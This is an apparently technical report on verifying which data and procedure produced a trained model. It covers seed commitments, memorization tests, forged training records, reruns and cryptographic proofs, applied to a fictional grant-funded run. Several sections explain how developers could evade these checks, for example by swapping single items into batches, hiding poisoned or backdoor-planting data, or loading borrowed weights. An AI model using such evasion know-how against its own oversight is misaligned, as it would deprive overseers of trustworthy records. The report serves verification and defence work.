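Choi and colleagues use the name proof-of-training-data for a protocol that shows which data produced a model. The developer gives the verifier a dataset, the settings and a series of checkpoints ending in the final weights. A valid protocol must

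- accept an honest record with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁, and
- reject with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂ any record that names a different dataset, if producing that record is computationally feasible at all.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The words "feasible at all" make the requirement stricter than proof-of-learning, because the protocol must reject a false record even if the developer spends as much compute on it as on the real run.

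Choi and colleagues divide the task into two requirements. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. Without further rules, the developer could easily violate this, for example by declaring that the run started from the finished weights. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced.

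A verifier could check faithfulness by repeating the whole run in pieces, but a government that did this routinely would need as much compute for audits as all its developers use for training. Any check that uses less compute will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few items. Choi and colleagues therefore offer practical tests but do not prove that they meet the definition.

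### A seed made from the data

To get uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data order. The developer has to compute its random seed from the dataset:

*s* = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ *r* ),

where d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset and *r* is a 32-bit number of the developer's choice, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Two public generators then turn *s* into the starting weights and into a shuffled order for the data. The last items in that order stay out of training and serve as held-out data for later tests.

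Suppose a dataset has five texts, and the developer later replaces one word in text 2. With invented values, the result would look like this:

| | Original dataset | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of text 2 | 61d7 | e80b |
| Seed *s* | 4f2c | b913 |
| First two starting weights | 0.013, −0.021 | −0.008, 0.030 |
| Data order | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 |

The hash of text 2 is part of the input to the outer hash, so altering text 2 changes the seed unpredictably. The generators turn the new seed into weights and an order unrelated to the old ones. The recorded checkpoints came from the original weights and order, so they do not fit the altered dataset. To find a dataset that does fit, the developer would have to guess and check, and with billions of items there are far too many possible orders for that.

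The same rule blocks two older ways of cheating. A developer can't choose starting weights close to the ones it wants to reach and pass them off as random. It also can't construct texts whose gradients push the model in a chosen direction, because it has to commit to the texts before it knows the weights they will act on. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could get around this with texts that push the model the same way from almost any weights, but nobody knows how to make such texts.

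The verifier can recompute the seed from the item hashes alone. If a Merkle tree replaced the plain list, the developer would need to reveal only the items the verifier asks for. The operator of a public cluster could also store *s* under the job number before job 4417 starts, which would establish the date of the commitment.

### What a model remembers from its latest data

The verifier still has to check that the developer followed the order it committed to, and retraining every stretch costs too much. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign. A language model does slightly better on texts it has just seen than on similar texts it has never seen, and the advantage is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the text. They measure it as

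M(d, Wᵢ) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on text d, both at checkpoint Wᵢ,

where the loss is the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has trained on them, so the change from one checkpoint to the next is more informative:

Δ(d, *i*) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

If the held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 over a stretch of training while the loss on one text falls from 3.20 to 3.10, then M, the held-out loss minus the text's loss, rises from 0 to 0.08. The model was probably trained on that text during that stretch.

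A single text is weak evidence of the training order, so the verifier tests a sample. It takes the median of Δ over the whole training set and counts how many sampled texts from the declared stretch lie above it. If the declared order were false, each text would have an even chance of lying above the median, and the probability that 65 or more out of 100 would do so is about 0.2%.

A related test estimates how much of the declared text the developer skipped. The verifier finds the value of Δ below which the lowest 10% of held-out texts lie, and calculates

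λ = share of declared texts below that value ÷ share of held-out texts below it.

Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped half of a stretch, at least about 5% of its texts should fall below the value, and λ should be at least 0.5. If only 0.8% fall below it, λ is 0.08 and the developer skipped no more than about 8% of the stretch. A high λ doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which stretches to retrain.

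### What the experiments caught

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, so it saw almost no text more than once. They also examined published checkpoints of the Pythia models, whose makers disclosed the exact data order. The effect was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million, and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

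The researchers then imitated several kinds of cheating:

| Manipulation | Memorization tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | Memory of earlier stretches stops abruptly at the join | A large jump in the weights |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The declared texts leave no trace | The weights may move evenly, so there may be none |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared texts in a stretch | λ rises, even for small amounts | Retraining gives different weights |
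| Adding 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one stretch | Nothing | An unusually large movement, which retraining confirms |

Sampling 1% of the data was enough for the tests on skipped texts and invented checkpoints. The verifier computes losses on that sample for the current and previous checkpoints, and on equally large samples of held-out and other training texts. That makes four loss calculations, each costing about a third as much as training on the same text:

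4 × 0.01 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3% of the cost of training.

This is about 900 GPU-hours for the fictional run. Retraining ten of the 200 stretches would add 3,370, and the whole check would still fit easily in the unused part of the grant.

The last row of the table matters most for a condition that forbids certain data. The verifier can't test whether the model remembers a text that the verifier doesn't have, so it can detect an addition only by checking how the weights moved or by retraining. A developer could make the movement look normal by skipping some declared text to make room for the secret text, although the test for skipped texts might then reveal the gap. Choi and colleagues concede that small additions escape all these checks, and that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a few texts that plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). The method also misses small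 direct changes to the weights. A developer might hide larger changes by using a lower learning rate than it reports, but Choi and colleagues did not test this.

Liu and Sharma later tested additions more directly. With 1% of the updates replayed, their fingerprint system detected added, removed and substituted text almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, the statistical tests of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect additions. Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first of its kind that is practical for models with more than a billion parameters. But their largest model was a quarter the size of the fictional one, and they used the billion-parameter runs mainly to measure speed and memory.

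### Training on data that do not exist yet

The seed rule needs a finished dataset before training starts, but reinforcement learning doesn't have one because the model produces much of its own data during training. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. By the time the data exist, the developer knows the weights that the data will update, and could again construct data to push the model in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their protocol.

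In 2023 that was a small exception. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers up to then had mainly scaled up pre-training, with "a tiny bit of other training on top". In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small by comparison. But it later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains had come only from training done after pre-training. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

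For some models, reinforcement learning may now use more compute than pre-training. The maker of the coding tool Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post. Reinforcement learning's share also depends on whether compute is measured in operations or GPU-hours. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% in pre-training. At the midpoints, the same number of operations takes twice as many GPU-hours in reinforcement learning, so it would take up a larger share of a grant's GPU-hours than of its operations.

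How much this matters depends on the grant condition. A rule that the developer must start from random weights concerns the beginning of pre-training, which the seed covers. A rule against health data also applies to later training, where a developer might use real patient cases as tasks. The developer can at least commit to the tasks and the scoring program in advance, since both exist before training. Liu and Sharma's method doesn't require the data beforehand, because it records each batch as the software uses it, and they expect it to work for any self-contained update rule. However, their experiments covered only pre-training. A record of which attempts at the tasks the developer used also would not show that the model produced them.

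### Different data, nearly the same update

Some researchers doubt that a training record can ever prove an item was absent, because different batches can produce nearly the same update. A developer that wants to deny using a text can forge the record, as researchers call it, by keeping all the checkpoints and replacing only the batches that contained the text. If each substitute batch leads to almost the same next checkpoint, the edited record will pass when a verifier checks it by retraining.

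The calculation in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* shows why large batches help the forger. If σ² measures how much the gradients of individual items vary, and a batch contains *b* randomly drawn items, then

probability that the batch gradient is more than ε from the overall average ≤ σ² ÷ (*b* × ε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two batches each within ε of the average are at most 2ε apart, so as batches grow, almost any two become interchangeable within a given tolerance.

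In the experiments, the forger sampled many batches that lacked a given image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 images gave an error of about 10⁻⁶. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the forger drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* extended the method to produce records that could be used to deny training on at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 87.8% of the pictures in CIFAR-10.

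Whether these records would fool a careful verifier depends on how much error the verifier tolerates. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors of forged batches with the rounding noise from honest retraining, using four networks of 1,600 to 5.7 million parameters. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise in 32-bit arithmetic and about 100 times the noise in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many developers use for large models. A verifier who had measured the noise would have rejected all of these forgeries.

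Forging was much more successful when only one item in a batch was replaced. In bfloat16, replacing one item in 100 sometimes produced an error as small as the noise. The error was smallest for items the model already predicted well, since these hardly affect the gradient. Suliman and colleagues also measured how much the noise depends on the hardware. For one network, it was about 10⁻⁸ when they repeated the computation on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on another type. With settings that force a fixed order of calculation, it was zero on the same chip but 10⁻⁶ on a different one. A verifier who sets the tolerance on one type of chip could therefore reject a genuine record from another.

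Other replies are theoretical. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced a particular checkpoint, and reports that they held at every checkpoint it sampled. According to Suliman and colleagues, though, this line of work assumes a verifier who tolerates no error. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) allows for some error and proves, under certain assumptions about the model, that the data points able to imitate a given gradient occupy a tiny part of the space of possible data, so a forger would need unusual data that a statistical test could detect. This seems less reassuring for the easiest forgery, where the forger replaces one item in a large batch with another ordinary item and relies on the average to hide the difference.

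The stronger reply to forging is to make the developer commit to its data before training. Forging relies on editing the data list afterwards. Under the seed rule, any edit changes the starting weights and the whole data order, so the forger would have to explain every checkpoint again instead of a few batches. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* itself concludes that the training procedure needs some constraints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also has developers commit to their data beforehand, because tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether it learned from a particular record.

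But a commitment doesn't stop a developer from cheating during the run. The developer could commit to a clean dataset, compute the seed from it, and then replace a clean text in a batch with a forbidden one. The recorded checkpoints would then come from the contaminated run. When the verifier retrains on the clean batch, the result may still match the recorded checkpoint within the tolerance, for the same reason that forging a single item works.

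### A condition against personal health data

To verify that a developer used no personal health data, a funding body needs to establish that the committed dataset contains none and that the developer trained on nothing else. Someone has to search the data to establish the first, since hashes don't reveal what the texts contain. The funding condition also has to define health data precisely enough for that search, including whether it covers text that another model generated from patient records.

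A developer may not want to open 8 terabytes of training text to an auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later choose a function and request its result on the committed data. Here, the function could count likely medical records. Liu and Sharma's records support a narrower search for a particular fragment of text, but a hospital would first have to know which patient's record to look for.

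The second part is harder. Suppose the developer secretly adds 100,000 patient records of 1,000 tokens each. That is 100 million tokens, or 0.005% of the fictional run, and would fill 25 batches. If all 25 are in the same stretch between checkpoints, a verifier who retrains ten random stretches out of 200 has a 5% chance of picking the right one. Replaying a random 1% of individual updates gives

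1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%.

If the developer instead spreads the records out, one in every fifth batch, the verifier will replay about 1,000 contaminated updates. But each contains a single record among 4 million tokens, so the replay has to be accurate enough to reveal a change in one four-thousandth of a batch. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the smallest addition that retraining revealed was 5% of a stretch, a thousand times the share these records make up. On a public cluster, the verifier may at least be able to replay the updates on the original type of chip with the original software, where the noise is lowest.

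*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* found that forging fails for items unlike the rest of the dataset, because no other batch has a similar gradient. A developer might therefore be unable to deny training on the record of a patient with a rare disease, but could still hide its use of a routine blood test that resembles many other texts. With present methods, a funding body can reasonably ask for evidence that a developer did not train on large amounts of health data, but it should not accept a training record as proof that no patient's data were used.

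### When the starting weights come from elsewhere

If the developer openly starts from another organisation's model, the seed can still fix the order of the new data, and a hash can identify the starting weights. But the record begins where the other organisation's training ended, so it contains no evidence about the original training data, which may include millions of health records. The developer could show at most that it added no health records itself. The funding body should therefore either limit the condition to data the developer added or require the original training record too.

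The Korean contest raised the problem of an undisclosed foreign model. Choi and colleagues list this among the things a verifier may want to detect, since a developer could use borrowed weights to save compute or to hide how much training a model has had. The seed rule gives a much better check than testing whether the first checkpoint looks random. The verifier recomputes the seed, generates the starting weights and compares them with the first checkpoint, which won't match if the weights were borrowed. Liu and Sharma's method needs the same safeguard, because it assumes the verifier already has the true starting weights.

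A dishonest developer could submit the correct random weights and load the foreign model afterwards. The record would then contain either a jump in the weights or invented checkpoints that show no memorization of the declared texts, just as it would if two runs had been joined. The verifier should therefore always retrain the first stretch of the run, as well as any stretch where the weights move unusually.

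The developer might also search for a seed whose random starting weights lead, through honest training on its declared data, to the foreign model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for most large networks. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a layer with only ten units already has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Training is equally likely to end in any of them, and the developer needs the one in the foreign model. They assume that these arrangements lie far apart, which is false for some very simple models, and leave open exactly when it holds. They suggest measuring the distances for a given model by rearranging its units, which a verifier could do with the final weights of job 4417.

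## Checking a run by repeating parts of it or by cryptographic proof

Secretly added data can go undetected in a rerun because the verifier has to tolerate the small differences that occur even when the developer is honest. If honest reruns reproduced the recorded weights exactly, the verifier could reject any difference. Even a single patient record swapped into a batch would almost certainly change the hash of the next checkpoint, however little it moved the weights. Some researchers try to make reruns match exactly, while others keep the tolerance and make it harder to exploit. Cryptographers want to replace the rerun with a mathematical proof supplied by the developer.

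### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

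A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the order of addition varies between types of GPU because they have different numbers of computing units, so the software divides the work differently, and because their memories deliver data with different delays. With the same software, seed and deterministic settings, repeated runs on one type of GPU produced identical models, but runs on three types produced three different models.

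The operator of a public cluster can avoid much of this by repeating job 4417 on the chips that ran it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much deterministic settings slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight H100s. The slowdown was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. The fictional run would need between 1,080 and 5,530 extra GPU-hours. The slowdown rises steeply when developers split individual layers across chips, because the deterministic ways of combining the pieces lost at least 64% of the bandwidth between GPUs. A model of 8 billion parameters probably doesn't require such splitting.

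Even then, an honest run might not repeat exactly. Chips occasionally make errors that nobody notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite figures of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours in large data centres, at which rate the fictional run would contain one to seven such errors. A verifier who finds a mismatch therefore has to find the cause before accusing anyone. The operator will also replace its chips eventually, and an outside verifier may never have had the same type.

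### Exact equality on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues have the developer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after every layer, which removes most differences between their chips' results. Differences can remain when a number is near a rounding boundary. If the model keeps two decimals, and the developer's chip produces 0.1249 where the auditor's produces 0.1251, they round to 0.12 and 0.13 and the two runs diverge. To prevent this, the developer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor uses the log to round down too.

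However, the auditor can't copy the direction of every rounding. If the developer rounds 0.1201 down to 0.12 and the auditor has 0.1199, rounding down too would give 0.11. The developer's software marks numbers this close to a two-decimal value as ones to ignore.

With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights in a full training run of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and in fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step.

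Since the developer can't predict which numbers those will be, it has to log all of them. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the fictional run would need

39 kilobytes × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 78 petabytes,

about 4,000 times as much as its 200 checkpoints, and a larger model would produce a longer log for each token. The slowdown would probably be worse too. An H100's peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about a fifteenth of its speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that the fictional run uses.

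*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does without the log by using a software library, RepOps, that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, large matrix multiplications took up to 30% longer, and training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on an A100 took about 60% longer. If the fictional run took 60% longer, it would need 107,800 GPU-hours, more than the whole grant.

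### Finding the first wrong step

Exact equality makes it possible to settle a disagreement without a judge who can repeat the whole run. The scheme of Srivastava and colleagues is "optimistic", which means that the developer's result stands unless somebody challenges it. If an auditor challenges job 4417, the procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor repeats the run and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of its 200 checkpoints. The developer has done the same during training.
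2. They compare roots. If the roots match, the challenge fails.
3. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch on which they disagree, and repeat this until they reach a single checkpoint. With 200 checkpoints this takes about eight rounds.
4. If they first disagree at checkpoint 118, a judge loads checkpoint 117, repeats the next 2,500 steps and sees whose hash is right.

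The judge would still need 337 GPU-hours. Arun and colleagues reduce this by making the two parties narrow the dispute further. Each party reruns the disputed stretch and saves 200 more hashes within it, which narrows the dispute to 12 or 13 steps. A third pass narrows it to one. Together, these reruns take each party about 0.5% of the computation used in the original run. The parties then compare hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, until they find one with identical inputs and different outputs. The judge has to calculate only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A court-appointed expert with one good machine could probably decide a dispute about a run on 512 chips.

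The guarantee holds if at least one of the parties that ran the job is honest. If the developer and the auditor collude, they report the same false hash and no dispute arises. A developer that knows the auditor's type of GPU could also exploit the rounding logs by choosing the logged roundings to favour one of several slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives too little freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, but they do not determine the full effect.

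Repeating the whole run to look for a dispute takes too much compute to do routinely, but the procedure works equally well when a verifier repeats one stretch and gets a different hash. A chip error would then appear as one wrong operation in an otherwise correct stretch. A careful cheat might imitate such errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing deliberate imitations from real chip errors as an unsolved problem.

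### Comparing gradients within a boundary

Exact equality is impractical when the verifier has different chips and the developer used ordinary, fast software. *OVIG* accepts small differences and measures them in the gradients instead of the weights. After the developer commits to its checkpoints, a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of training. For each stretch, the committee uses the same batch to calculate the gradient at the repeated weights and at the saved weights. It then takes the difference between the two gradients for every weight or for a random sample of weights.

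Proof-of-learning reduces all differences to one distance, so it can miss a large change to a few weights among millions of ordinary differences. The committee instead sorts the differences and compares them with separate limits at 23 percentiles, including the median and the maximum. The stretch must pass at every percentile, for both absolute and relative differences.

To set these limits, the researchers repeated honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and recorded the largest differences. They multiply the limits by three for actual checks. Even without this margin, fewer than 0.5% of honest steps failed. With the margin, up to 1.1% of honest stretches failed when the researchers applied limits from one dataset to another.

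The check caught every instance of four simple kinds of cheating, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and altering the input data. In a harder test, an attacker who knew the limits pushed the model towards chosen wrong predictions as strongly as the limits allowed. The attacker targeted the 100 predictions the model was least certain about. In Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attacker changed 86 of them with no check and none with the gradient limits. A limit on the distance between weights also stopped the attack when checkpoints were one step apart, but when they were 2,000 steps apart the attacker changed all 100. The fictional run's checkpoints are 2,500 steps apart, so a distance limit may not protect it.

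Most of the Qwen3-4B tests trained only about 25 million of the model's parameters, and the method is designed for adapting finished models, not for pre-training. *OVIG* puts the added computing at 14.3% for a modelled run of a million steps in which a five-member committee checks 5% of the stretches. That figure excludes setting the limits, which may have to be repeated when the model or the hardware changes substantially. The committee sees the training data for the stretches it repeats, and a majority of its members must be honest.

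The scheme combines detection with a financial penalty, as the developer loses a deposit if a stretch fails. In the modelled run, the necessary deposit was about $490 when the committee checked 5% of the stretches and $2,440 when it checked 1%. A funding body could get a similar effect by holding back part of a grant until the checks are complete.

### SciCheck, from blueprint to verdict

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed SciCheck for scientists who verify each other's models. Nobody knows the best settings for a model before trying some out, so SciCheck lets scientists experiment without keeping records. When a configuration seems worth verifying, the scientist posts a blueprint specifying the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure to a tamper-evident ledger, and only then starts the run to be verified. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, so a scientist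 who eventually passes can't hide earlier failed attempts at verification.

The check then works like this:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the software saves the starting state, the list of batches and the final weights.
2. At the end of each epoch, the scientist combines the hashes of these files into a Merkle tree and posts its root.
3. A number that did not exist before, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps those and deletes the others, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the tests.
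4. The verifier loads the starting state of each chosen segment, repeats the 50 steps and measures how far the result is from the saved weights, relative to how far the weights moved.
5. The run fails if the error in any segment exceeds the tolerance. The verifier normally sets this at ten times the largest error found when repeating segments of its own honest run.

SciCheck also includes a statistical check of the gradients, which needs a reference run that makes verification take more computation than retraining. In the tests, re-execution alone did as well as both checks together on two types of network and slightly better on the third. Repeating ten segments took at most 1.4 seconds, while retraining a network of 300,000 parameters took between 6 and 25 seconds.

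The main experiment covered 1,620 runs of networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The F1 score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of rejected runs that were false with the share of false runs that the verifier rejected.

| Network and task | F1 score | Honest runs rejected | False runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network, particle physics data | 0.966 | 0% | 4.4% |
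| Image network, cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 3.7% |

The verifier rejected every run in which the scientist had reversed the signs of some gradients or corrupted some training examples. The only false runs that passed were those in which the scientist had skipped part of the training and invented the record of that part. When the scientist invented 10% of the run, 31% to 47% of these runs passed. At 30%, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did.

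### How many checks are enough

These rates follow from simple arithmetic. If a share *s* of the segments is false, a random draw lands on a genuine one with probability 1 − *s*. The chance that *k* draws all land on genuine segments is (1 − *s*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

With *s* = 10% and *k* = 10, the chance of detection is about 65%, so 35% of false runs should pass, which is roughly what Nguyen and colleagues measured. The true chance is slightly higher because the sample is drawn without repeats.

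If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks catch one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. If only 1% are false, the number of checks needed for the same probability is

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, or 299 checks.

The resources needed to check the fictional run depend on segment length. The table compares the 200 segments between the run's saved checkpoints with segments of 50 steps, the length used in SciCheck.

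| | 2,500 steps each | 50 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| Number of segments | 200 | 10,000 |
| One check | 337 GPU-hours | 6.7 GPU-hours |
| 60 checks, if 5% are false | 20,200 GPU-hours | 404 GPU-hours |
| 95% detection, if 1% are false | 52,200 GPU-hours (155 checks, without repeats) | 2,015 GPU-hours (299 checks) |
| Storage for all checkpoints | 19.2 terabytes | 960 terabytes |

Checking short segments takes about one-fiftieth of the compute but requires fifty times as many checkpoints. Deleting the checkpoints that aren't drawn for checking solves most of the storage problem. However, the fictional run passes through its data once, so a root posted once per epoch would arrive only after training had finished. Posting a root every hour would work better. The developer would accumulate about 76 checkpoints, or 7.3 terabytes, each hour and could delete most of them after the draw. It would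 still keep the usual 200 for later disputes.

The formula holds only if the developer can't predict the draws. If the verifier announces a total of 299 draws and reveals them hour by hour, the developer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, here 3%, so that past draws don't help the developer predict future ones.

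It also assumes that a false segment always fails. In one test, the tolerance for the network was so loose that a segment passed even though the scientist had computed only 35 of its 50 steps. The segments must form one continuous run that ends in the submitted model. Otherwise a developer could submit genuine segments from one run and a model from another. Comparing the hash of the weights at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next would prevent this.

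Random checks are weak against a developer who needs to fake only one segment. The developer could load another model's weights in the middle of a segment and train honestly from there. A verifier that checked 299 of 10,000 segments would find the false one only 3% of the time. The operator's software should therefore measure how much the weights change in each segment before the developer deletes any files, so that the verifier can add the segments with the largest changes to the random sample.

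All of this is extrapolation, since the fictional model has 16,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the SciCheck tests. The sampling formula doesn't depend on model size, but the errors in honest reruns do, and so does the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues did not implement the ledger or test against attackers who design false records to pass re-execution.

### Proofs that keep the data hidden

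Anyone who repeats part of a run sees its weights and some of its data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and a description of the training procedure. The developer then proves that applying this procedure to data from the hashed dataset produces the final weights. The training examples, gradients and optimizer states stay hidden.

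The software translates each training step into a large system of equations between whole numbers. The equations have a solution only if the step follows the rules. The developer proves that it knows a solution, and without one it has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. The software can then combine the proofs for successive steps into one short proof for the whole run. If the calculation is exact, checking this proof would expose even one secretly added patient record, because the final weights would no longer follow from the committed data.

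The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Arun and colleagues estimate that it is at least 10,000 times that of the original run, which would be at least 674 million GPU-hours for the fictional run. A 2024 protocol by Abbaszadeh and colleagues was tested on a small image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues, or about 15 minutes according to Arun and colleagues. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving 500,000 steps one after another would take 14 years.

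Proofs take less computation for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The largest training proof in a June 2026 comparison by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is VeriLoRA's, for one LoRA step on a model with 13 billion parameters. It took about 250 seconds on an A100. Most of the model's parameters stayed fixed, so this is far from a proof of pre-training.

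*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (October 2025) describes a scheme that also uses LoRA. Proving a step took 16.8 seconds with smaller added matrices and 31.2 seconds with larger ones. Four GPUs combined 10,000 step proofs in under nine minutes, and a laptop checked the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds. These times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because the paper does not give the size of the base model.

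The scheme's tags are useful for grant conditions. Each training example carries a tag, such as "medical", and the developer can prove that an epoch included no more than a set number of medical examples, without revealing any of them. Somebody still has to assign the tags correctly, and the proof covers only the data added in fine-tuning.

Existing proofs also need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas GPUs train with rounded floating-point numbers, so developers have to prove an approximation of the usual calculation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the approximation made the model's prediction scores 2% to 3% worse and required small tolerances, which weaken the guarantee against tiny changes.

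### A plan for proving frontier runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could become affordable for the largest models if they covered random samples of the actual floating-point calculation. The developer would commit to its data, architecture and starting weights, then hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every training step. A device on the network, preferably one installed by the auditor, would separately hash the traffic between machines, making it harder to invent hashes for a computation that never took place.

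When the auditor challenges a step, the developer would repeat it on its own GPUs and prove that randomly chosen results match both the hashes and the declared calculation. By the same formula as before, if an error affects 1% of a set of results, the chance of missing it with 4,605 random entries is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The auditor would learn neither the data nor the architecture.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, the paper estimates that training would slow by 2% to 10%. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost roughly $14,000. The auditor would therefore request proofs of only about ten complete steps in a run of 100,000, along with thousands of smaller proofs. Together, these proofs would cost an estimated $326,000.

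These are estimates for a system that does not exist yet. The researchers measured the slowdown from deterministic settings but not the speed of the proofs. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. If this turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The plan excludes reinforcement learning and models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, such as Solar Open.

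### Choosing a method for a public cluster

| Approach | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Cost | What others see | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | At least one honest auditor | Training 1.2 to 1.4 times as long; audit repeats the full run | Auditor sees everything | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning |
| Fixed order of addition (Arun and colleagues) | At least one honest party among those that run the job | About 60% slower, plus a second full run | Every party that runs the job sees everything | 1 billion |
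| Gradient limits (*OVIG*) | Honest committee majority | 14.3% in a modelled run | Committee sees the chosen stretches | 4 billion, mostly with 25 million trained |
| Blueprint and random segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | An honest verifier | 1.5 to 2.3 times retraining, mostly for the reference run | Verifier sees the chosen segments | 500,000 |
| LoRA proof (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Cryptography and correct data tags | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Hashes, settings and totals | Not stated |
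| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Cryptography and the network device | 2% to 10%, estimated | Hashes and approximate size | None |

For the fictional run, the most practical choice is probably to train with deterministic settings and let the verifier repeat 299 short segments on the operator's own chips. This would take between 3,100 and 7,500 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the GPU-hours the declared run leaves unused. The verifier should do this soon after training, while the cluster still has the same chips and software. It would have to trust the operator's machines during the rerun, or repeat a few segments elsewhere and accept small numerical differences. Before relying on exact equality, the operator should test it across all 64 machines, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on only one machine.

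## Showing that no training run was left out of the record

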